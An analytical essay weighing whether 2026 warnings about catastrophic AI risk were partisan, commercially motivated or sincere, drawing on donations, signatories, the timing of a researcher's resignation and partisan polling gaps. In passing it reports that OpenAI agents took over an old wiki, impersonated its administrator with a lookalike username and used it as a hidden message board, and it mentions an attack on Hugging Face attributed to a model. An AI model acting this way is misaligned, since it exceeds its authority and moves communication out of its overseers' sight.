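Anthropic's staff gave their largest sum, about $3.2 million, to Public First, which supports AI safety rules and has separate affiliates for Democratic and Republican candidates. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May 2026, gave $100,000 to each affiliate. Public First calls itself bipartisan, but its main political committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 and passed $3.3 million of it to the Democratic affiliate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*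 (2026).

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to two networks of political committees. One, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI rules, and the other, MAGA Inc., supports Trump. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores, a Democrat whom Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat. In this case donors split by party over whether they wanted stricter rules, which is broadly consistent with the membership claim.

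The committees' total spending gives the claim less support. Futurism, citing figures from the Los Angeles Times, reports that the two committees linked to Anthropic had put $11 million into Democratic candidates and $5.2 million into Republican ones. For the two linked to OpenAI, the figures were $14.1 million and $8 million. The Democratic share was therefore 68% on the side that wants stricter rules and 64% on the side that doesn't, which is hardly a partisan divide. The 64% may be too high, because Leading the Future spent $6 million attacking Bores, and the newspaper may have counted this as money spent "on Democrats". Without it, the OpenAI-linked money would split almost evenly.

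### Conservatives who want limits

Many conservatives warn about catastrophic AI risk, so Trump was wrong to write that the people behind the AI scare "are all Radical Left Dumocrats".

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, lists them among the first signers, along with Susan Rice, who worked in the White House under Obama and Biden. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also names Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. (The Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher.) CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* said Bannon's support might reflect growing unease about AI on the populist right, while people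 with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts in Trump's administration.

Elon Musk is the hardest case for the membership claim. He compared building AI to summoning a demon in 2014, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million the next year, and signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In 2024 he spent more than $250 million helping elect Trump and other Republicans. Some of the field's earliest money also came from the right. Peter Thiel, who spoke for Trump at the 2016 Republican convention, had earlier given more than $1 million to the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he has since turned against the people who warn.

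In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles, one of which repeats the October demand for a prohibition almost word for word. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), names Bannon, Beck and Moore among the supporters, along with Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. On the left it names Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 individual signers and 313 organisations.

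Signing this declaration is weaker evidence that someone fears catastrophe than signing the October statement. Most of the declaration's 33 principles concern other things, such as protecting children from manipulative chatbots, labelling AI-written text, and preventing monopolies. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the main American union federation, attached its own statement, which supports "the spirit" of the principles and lists eight policies. All eight are about workers' interests and rights or the openness of AI systems, and none is about superintelligence.

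Conservative supporters can have different reasons from computer scientists. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. He objects to the purpose of the technology, so his objection would stand even if engineers could prove that superintelligence would always obey them. Still, he directed it at a Republican-run government, which one would not expect from a Democratic scare campaign.

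The lists of signatories show that a conservative can publicly worry about AI without having to leave the conservative movement. We can't use them to work out what share of the people who worry about AI are conservative, because a campaigner who already has many Democratic professors will work harder to recruit Steve Bannon than to find another professor.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought part of this coalition together in Washington on 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts. Before the event, The National's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to join AI event in Washington* (2026) listed participants including the Archbishop of San Francisco, the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar and the leaders of several unions. Nearly 300 people filled the ballroom to hear Sanders, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders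 and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says more than 650 people attended the one-day event.

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, but "as American as apple pie". He called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing", but also said Congress had been asleep under both parties. He spoke directly about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping human control.

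Bannon spoke next. He said "We're not doomers," then complained about the arrogance of technology leaders and promised not to give them "carte blanche". He and Sanders disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, whereas Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

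It is debatable whether Bannon counts as someone warning of catastrophe. He signed a call for prohibition whose introduction mentions possible human extinction, but at the Assembly he mostly attacked the power of a few rich men, which Sanders also attacked. The two may have agreed more about whom they distrust than about what a superintelligent machine would do. So the Assembly is strong evidence that the demand for limits crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that fear of extinction does.

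### Compared with whom?

If 80% of the American researchers who warn about AI were Democrats, we would still need to know the politics of the researchers who don't warn to tell whether the movement was partisan. The table uses invented numbers for a field of 1,000 researchers, each a Democrat or a Republican. In every row, 200 researchers warn, and 160 of them are Democrats.

| Democrats among the 800 who do not warn | Share of all Democrats who warn | Share of all Republicans who warn |
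|---|---|---|
| 400 (50%) | 160 of 560 (29%) | 40 of 440 (9%) |
| 640 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 720 (90%) | 160 of 880 (18%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

If half of the other researchers are Democrats, a Democrat is about three times as likely to warn as a Republican, which would support the membership claim. If 80% of the others are Democrats, members of both parties are equally likely to warn. If 90% are, Republicans are more likely to warn, even though four out of five people who warn are still Democrats. The share of Democrats among people who warn is the same in all three cases, so it can't show on its own whether party makes a difference.

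Even the first row wouldn't show that party was the cause. Democrats might be more likely to work in universities, and professors might speak more freely than people whose employers sell AI. A careful study would compare researchers of both parties in similar jobs.

None of the surveys or donation records described above can fill in this table with real data. AE Studio surveyed only alignment researchers and effective altruists. Field surveyed both worried and unworried experts but did not ask about their politics. Federal filings show which candidates a person donated to, but not whether that person expects a catastrophe. A good way to get the answer would be to add a question about politics to Grace's next survey and analyze the American respondents separately.

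*Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, by Pardes and Burke, found that 15% of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta during one midterm cycle went to Republicans. If AI researchers who don't warn resemble other technology workers, most of them support Democrats too. The comparison is imperfect because few of these employees study AI, and people who donate tend to be more partisan than people who don't.

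Transformer's tracker applies the same rules to Google's staff as to Anthropic's, so the two can be compared more closely. Google employees gave $274,451 to candidates involved in the AI fight. About 7% went to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, and nearly all the rest went to Democrats, many of whom Anthropic's staff also supported. Anthropic, where warnings are part of the company's public image, therefore looks only slightly more Democratic than Google. However, some of the Google donors may also be worried about catastrophe, in which case the comparison would understate any political difference between people who worry and people who don't.

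AE Studio's two surveys are evidence against the membership claim. In them, 55% of full-time alignment researchers were progressive, compared with 80% of effective altruists who work on other things. If left-wing politics produced the worry about AI, one might expect the reverse. But about 90% of the alignment researchers were men, compared with about two-thirds of the effective altruists, and men tend to be less progressive than women, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

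A shared political outlook can do harm even when it is no stronger among the people who warn than in the rest of the field. People who mostly agree with one another may overlook the same weak step in an argument, or propose regulation before considering anything else. That is a reason to want more conservatives checking the work, and it applies equally to researchers who say there is nothing to worry about, if they lean the same way.

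### Critics on the left

Some of the harshest critics of the extinction warnings are on the left. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, became well known for a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They and their co-authors argued that language models string together likely words without understanding them, and that building ever larger ones uses energy and spreads prejudice.

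In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors of that paper answered the pause letter that Musk had signed. They wanted regulation, too, but they argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from harm that companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise paradise from AI and people who predict doom are both hyping it, since both tell the public that the product is enormously powerful.

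Gebru has also attacked the field's funding. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced both the race to build superintelligent machines and the fear of them to a family of ideas that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and argued that these ideas have roots in eugenics. Much of this resembles right-wing criticism, such as RedState's complaint about entangled funders and Toscano's about transhumanists. But the left-wing critics suspect rich technologists of using the warnings to escape regulation of what they do now, whereas Sacks thinks they want more regulation.

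The complaint about distraction can be partly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, describes three experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which they still rated as the greater concern. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It doesn't show whether the same is true of foundations and lawmakers, who have limited money and time, and Gebru's complaint is largely about them.

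Gebru and Bender also dispute the danger, but the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 counts against their doubts about language models, as it does against LeCun's. A critic can accept this and still say that OpenAI should be liable for the attack under ordinary law, as it would be for any other faulty product that damaged someone else's property.

As with Bannon, a few well-known critics can show that a political camp is divided, but not how evenly. Some people who dislike the extinction warnings are also willing to work with those who give them. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, criticised Hinton in 2023 for dwelling on future machines when existing ones were already harming people. Three years later, Whittaker endorsed the declaration that Bengio and Bannon signed, including its clause on superintelligence.

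## Do election timing or company profits explain the warnings?

Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026, exactly eight weeks before the midterm elections. By the end of that week a former president and a former secretary of state, both Democrats, had taken up the subject. Readers may reasonably wonder whether the timing was a coincidence.

The Patriot Post attributes a change in Democrats' message on AI to their fear of failing to retake the House. Kamala Harris had once said it was imperative for the United States to remain the global leader on AI, but in September she called for slowing frontier AI development. The commentator Sasha Stone likens the alarm to an "October surprise", a late shock that upsets an election. She suggests it was meant for young voters, because they distrust AI and Democrats needed them to turn out.

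Both arguments are about politicians. Whether researchers spoke out to help Democrats is a separate question, and the dates largely settle it.

### The dates of the warnings

In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, Welborn (2026) shared an editorial from the site Issues & Insights that says the panic about AI "can't be organic". But the editorial also notes that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warned of extinction three years earlier, and Stephen Hawking twelve years earlier.

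Hawking gave that warning while Obama was president. Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of AI, in 2019, during Trump's first term. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out in 2023, when a Democratic administration would have borne any embarrassment from alarm about poorly controlled AI. Hinton gave the BBC his estimate of the chance of extinction in December 2024, a month after the presidential election.

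A rough calculation shows how surprising the September date is. Federal elections are 104 weeks apart, so the eight weeks before one make up a thirteenth of the cycle. Take five prominent warnings: the open letter of January 2015, the two texts of 2023, the superintelligence statement of October 2025 and Coxon's thread. If the dates had nothing to do with elections, the chance that at least one would fall in those eight weeks is

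1 − (12/13)⁵ ≈ 33%

One of these five warnings came near an election, which is unremarkable. A different list would give a somewhat different figure, but warnings timed to help a party should mostly come near elections.

The editorial's better question is why this warning, out of so many, became a sensation. The events of the summer are a likely answer. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 21st. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a conservative student newspaper, gives the dates of the events that followed. Two days after the disclosure, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. The letter from 1,300 laboratory employees came out on 28 July, and on 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page investigation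 of the attack.

Days before Coxon's post, the public learned that OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how the agents impersonated the site's administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover for months before it told anyone.

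People chose when to disclose these incidents, even if nobody chose when they happened. But a company that wanted to frighten voters would have had little reason to withhold the wiki story since the spring. Disclosures also continued after Coxon's, with OpenAI announcing six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models on 17 September, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

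### What Democrats did with the warnings

The Los Angeles Times reported that Obama used his 10 September fundraiser with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to urge the party to prepare "a framework for a very public conversation" about AI, which he said was moving very fast in private hands. On television the next morning, Hillary Clinton said AI was becoming "too dangerous" to let partisanship paralyse Washington. She proposed a commission that would work as fast as Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme she called the one good thing Trump did in his first term. She also told the administration to "get off of the lies" and stop worrying about ballrooms.

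Clinton made a bipartisan proposal in a partisan tone. Obama was clearly giving his party campaign advice. Other politicians moved even faster. *Follow the Power*, a pseudonymous partisan newsletter by amuse on X, reports that a senator cited Coxon's thread within 15 hours and a governor within 16.

Democrats therefore did use the warnings, but they were reacting to a message that was already spreading, as politicians do with a bad jobs report. Harris, too, cited the industry leaders who had called for a slower pace the previous weekend. Her change of emphasis may well have been opportunistic, but it is possible to want both to lead and to slow down, although The Patriot Post argues otherwise. A country that is a year ahead could lose six months by slowing down and still lead, provided its rivals did not speed up.

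If a campaign and the researchers were in contact *before* 8 September, this assessment would change, so the claims about what led to Coxon's resignation are worth checking carefully.

### Was Coxon's resignation coordinated?

According to amuse on X, which sets out a case that Sacks had made on the *All-In* podcast, the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive at 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared. The newspaper must have known in advance. Sources often give reporters a story early on condition that they hold it, so the timing proves preparation but does not identify anyone behind it.

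Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that three well-known campaigners on AI risk reposted the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Those people quickly amplified what he wrote. He also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

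The most damaging evidence concerns whether Coxon had help from a public relations firm. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) describes an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. Pirate Wires obtained an email in which DEY. Ideas + Influence, a firm that also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Two people with direct knowledge said the firm was working with him. Coxon replied "Not at all" when the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him that same day whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing and coming out.

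Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it. Althouse's blog post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) points out the loopholes in "work", "organizations" and "before". An email from the day after the thread is compatible with the narrower denial, but both the email and the group chat are hard to reconcile with "Not at all". RedState adds that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to run alongside Coxon's launch. If that is right, the firm knew about the launch beforehand. Neither Coxon nor DEY answered Pirate Wires' questions, and readers have good reason to trust him less about how he organised his publicity.

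But none of this evidence involves a political party. RedState notes that DEY's clients include the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, which it regards as left-wing funders, but a client list does not show who, if anyone, paid for Coxon's interviews. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that DEY has also represented Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the extinction warnings. The article adds that the investigation does not establish that Coxon made anything up.

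The funding claim rests on a scholarship of about $20,000 that Coxon received in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Ben Goertzel gives the exact figure as $20,159 in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), but warns that the records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the predictions of doom, thinks that Coxon's fear is sincere but that the launch was orchestrated by a movement Coxon had joined before he worked on a frontier model. He says Coxon joined the AI labs to change them from inside.

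The Hindustan Times profile supports part of that story, since Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. Other evidence fits less well with the idea that he was an infiltrator. A friend once tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he continued. A former OpenAI colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety.

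Whichever version is right, the scholarship is evidence against the election theory. If Coxon belonged to a movement worried about AI in 2022, he did not invent the worry for the 2026 midterms.

RedState reports that he also gave up Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, meaning before he had earned the right to keep them. It reports that he still owns equity in OpenAI, which strict rules could make less valuable. But he also became famous, and he told *TIME* that he hoped to do public work like Kokotajlo's.

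Most of the longer accounts that allege a plot stop short of claiming that anyone gave orders. The amuse on X newsletter lists large grants from a fund associated with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, including $516,000 recommended for Encode AI in 2025, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Sayer Ji's *The Eight-Year Influence Operation* (2026) originally stated that ControlAI, a London group, had drafted Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Ji later corrected this, because ControlAI had only been consulted, and wrote that nothing in the story required secret coordination.

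That leaves a network of people who share beliefs and donors, knew a resignation was coming, and promoted it hard. Campaigners of all kinds work this way, including those on the other side of this dispute. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes marketing agencies, working for the sister organisation of the industry's anti-regulation committee, that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. They also approached a journalist, who published the offer. Obsolete also argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. That is persuasive about the size of the response, though organisers may still have started it.

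### How fear might pay

A company could profit from warnings in several ways, and they don't all fit together.

Warnings might work as advertising, because customers may conclude that a model its own makers fear must be powerful. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. But that same month an investor, Gavin Baker, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and made business harder. He wanted Amodei to be more cheerful. Amodei replied that the public's hostility came from a "crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

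An advertisement would also normally present the AI's power as under control, but Hubinger wrote that his employer had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Sacks has long preferred the second explanation, regulatory capture. Baker made his complaint on *All-In*, where he also said he had heard from several people that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and repeated his old charge against Amodei. He said a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that companies would wait for approval of their models while China raced ahead.

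Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and *help* smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, and others cover only the most advanced models.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety law costs each company $20 million a year and exempts those with revenue below $500 million. An exempt start-up would pay nothing, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, and a company just over the threshold would pay about 4%. Amodei's reply holds for start-ups, which are the companies Sacks usually says he is defending, but not for a mid-sized challenger starting to catch up. A rule covering only the most capable models has a similar effect, because a rival starts paying when it reaches the frontier.

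Jeremy Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, sides with Amodei. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, though he grants that big chains find compliance easier. But restaurants are cheap to open, while Amodei himself says AI tends towards concentration because computing power is so expensive. A modest extra burden could therefore matter more in AI than it does for restaurants.

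The third explanation, which Sacks stressed in his September post, is that official approval would protect the companies from lawsuits. Companies do have this incentive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims about its safety. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer. Whether approval would protect an AI company depends on the law Congress writes. Amodei's three-part plan of 12 September asked for resident evaluators and agreed standards, not a government licence for each model.

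Public warnings are also a poor way to escape lawsuits. An injured person usually has a stronger case if the company could foresee the harm, and a chief executive who publishes an essay about agents taking over the internet has made this much easier to prove. A company worried mainly about liability would do better to lobby quietly. Sacks has a stronger argument about antitrust law, because Amodei did ask for government support for agreements among competitors. Such agreements could protect both the public and the companies' market share.

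### Costs, and people with nothing to sell

Trump had asked why business leaders would want ruinous regulation. Companies do sometimes ask for regulation. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, while smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. The company probably had a commercial motive, though that did not make cigarettes any less deadly. But it did not expect the law to bankrupt it. So Trump's point is a reason to think the executives are sincere only if strong AI rules would ruin their companies.

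OpenAI's postponed share offering also counts in their favour, because the delay makes the company and its investors wait for money. This evidence is not conclusive, since outsiders can't check that safety was the reason, and the months after a hacking scandal are a bad time to sell shares. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after the July attack and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, which is harder to explain as a show for the public. Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares to the public as early as that autumn.

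Many of the people who warn about catastrophic AI risk own no shares in AI companies. Turing and Good gave their warnings before there was an AI industry. Soares and Yudkowsky want to stop the race to superintelligence, which would ruin Anthropic's plans as well as its competitors'.

Critics reply that the money reaches such people indirectly. Crozier (2026) makes this complaint in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes one version of it. Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit, and his philanthropic money supports AI safety groups. *Forbes* put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, possibly worth over $7 billion. Protos did not verify the accusation that this arrangement amounts to a scheme. Moskovitz says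 he does not benefit personally from the shares, and METR says it takes no funding from AI laboratories, though they give it substantial free use of their models for testing.

These ties make the groups less independent witnesses, but they do less to explain why the groups warn. If alarm led to rules that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a $7 billion stake would lose $700 million. A donor who cared only about the stake would support mild warnings and rules and avoid anyone demanding a prohibition. But Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a demand for a prohibition.

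Trump himself has a financial stake in AI. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars spent on shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

It is possible to distrust the companies completely and still fear what they are building. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", according to Truthout. But Greer thinks people should believe them about the danger, and wants Congress to impose strict rules and hold the companies liable for harm, without letting them write the policy. This position accepts nearly everything Sacks says about motives but not his conclusion, because a rule written by independent critics, with liability intact, would not serve the companies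 in the way he describes.

### What each motive predicts

The left-hand column of this table lists events that happened. The other columns show how likely each motive would have made them.

| What happened | Motive: help Democrats | Motive: profit | Motive: sincere worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent warnings under Biden | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Warnings from people with no stake in an AI company | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
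| OpenAI resisted liability for harm | No prediction | Likely | Less likely |
| OpenAI held back large training runs | No prediction | Less likely | Likely |
| Amodei renewed his warning after the midterms | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

A wish to help Democrats is the weakest explanation. It may have motivated some individuals, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern of warnings. Profit explains more, and probably shapes what the companies ask for, particularly on liability and on agreements with competitors. But it can't explain the warnings from academics or those made before the companies existed. Sincere worry fits most of the record but doesn't easily explain the companies' resistance to liability, though an executive can be both worried about AI and motivated by profit.

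Commercial and partisan motives are also different, and in September 2026 they conflicted. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, so a company that wanted favourable rules needed Republican votes and Trump's signature. An election scare that helped Democrats would have angered the people it had to persuade. It made more sense to court both parties, and Anthropic did. The Stanford Review, which cites Anthropic's donations as evidence of a scheme, ranks the company second among contributors to the campaign committee of Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and first among contributors to that of Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

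Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group behind Public First and its two party affiliates. Anthropic barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that the group passed to those committees came from other donors, whom it will not name, so the public cannot check what those donors wanted.

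## Do Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they fear AI?

Most polls from 2026 found Democrats somewhat more worried about AI than Republicans, with large numbers worried in both parties. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. It is usually modest when pollsters ask whether AI threatens humanity, but it exceeds 20 points on some questions about the pace and regulation of AI, and reaches 65 points when the question names Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

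### The Politico poll

Public First, a London research firm separate from the American political group of the same name, conducted Politico's much-quoted poll. It surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, and Trump called the fear a hoax on the 14th. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), an article on a conservative site, breaks down the answers by 2024 vote.

Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (72% versus 61%). In both groups, 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so. Another 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk, while 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters saw a moderate risk.

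Republicans and Democrats differ little in how often they gave the most extreme answer, but the gap grows to 9 points when people who saw a significant risk are included, and to 11 when those who saw a moderate risk are added. Blaze Media concluded that both sides "have the same fear", and on the left, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also reported little difference between the parties, but this is true only of the most extreme answer.

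The larger figures are hard to interpret because people differ on what "moderate" means. One person might call a 2% chance of extinction moderate while another calls it enormous. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* uses the total for all adults, which includes 26 points from people who chose "moderate". The matching 17% figures also call for some caution, because some people click through online polls without reading them. If these people are equally common in both parties, their answers make the parties look more alike than they are.

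Politico also asked about pausing AI development to reduce the risks. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for carrying on.

The 14-point gap in support for a pause could come from disagreement about the danger or from dislike of a pause itself. The number of Harris voters who wanted a pause was about 81% of the number who saw at least a moderate risk. For Trump voters, the figure was about 72%. If it had also been 81%, about 49% of Trump voters would have wanted a pause, instead of 44%. On this rough calculation, 9 of the 14 points reflect different views of the danger, and 5 reflect Trump voters' greater reluctance to pause. The calculation assumes that people who want a pause also see the risk, which is likely but not certain.

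### The margin of error of a gap

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error for the whole sample. The margin for a gap between two parties is considerably larger, because each party is only part of the sample and chance affects both figures. For a simple random sample, the formula is:

margin of the gap = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each party that gave the answer, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people surveyed in each party. The 1.96 gives a 95% margin, so the measured gap would be within the margin of the true gap in about 19 out of 20 such samples. With 800 people surveyed in each party and answers near 50%, the margin is about ±5 percentage points.

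Few polls have 800 people from each party. A May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026) had a weighted total of 2,060 adults, including only 602 Democrats and 614 Republicans. With 600 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the parties is nearly ±6 points.

Weighting increases the margin of error further. If a sample has too few young men, for instance, the pollster counts each one as more than one person, so the result depends more on a few individuals. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with a number called the design effect. For the summer survey in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, the design effect was 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents gave about as much precision as 790 people in a simple random sample. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, or about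 1.3, so ±5 points becomes a little over ±6.

If Politico's two groups had about 600 people each and a similar design effect, the 11-point gap on AI destroying humanity would have a margin of error of roughly ±7 points. The difference is probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points or as large as 18. This margin accounts only for random variation in who answers, not for a badly worded question or an online panel whose members differ from other people of the same age, sex and party.

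Republicans and Democrats may differ even when the gap between them in a poll is smaller than its margin of error. If a poll finds a gap of 5 points with a margin of 7, the true gap could be zero or as large as 12.

### The polls side by side

The table compares Politico's results with others from 2026. Two rows come from the polling company YouGov. One is from *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September, and the other is from a poll for *The Economist* that YouGov (2026) reported in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers the AP-NORC poll, by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports Annenberg's spring survey.

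*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants rules for advanced AI. It draws on a panel of people who volunteered to take online surveys.

The gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, in percentage points.

| Poll and dates, 2026 | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% (Harris voters) | 17% (Trump voters) | 0 |
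| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) | 11 |
| YouGov, September | US adults | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
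| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group), 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group), 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Support export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | −11 |
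| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults | Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The pollsters also sorted people differently. Annenberg counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which left only 157 independents among 1,320 people. In the CBS News/YouGov poll in May, about a third of the sample was independent. Politico grouped people by their 2024 votes, so its two groups exclude anyone who didn't vote. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

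### Belief in the danger

The most surprising result is that Republicans were more concerned than the average voter on the question closest to loss of control. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters, conducted from 28 February to 2 March, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 58% for Republicans, 61% for supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% for very conservative voters. Voters who weren't Republicans, taken together, were therefore below 52%.

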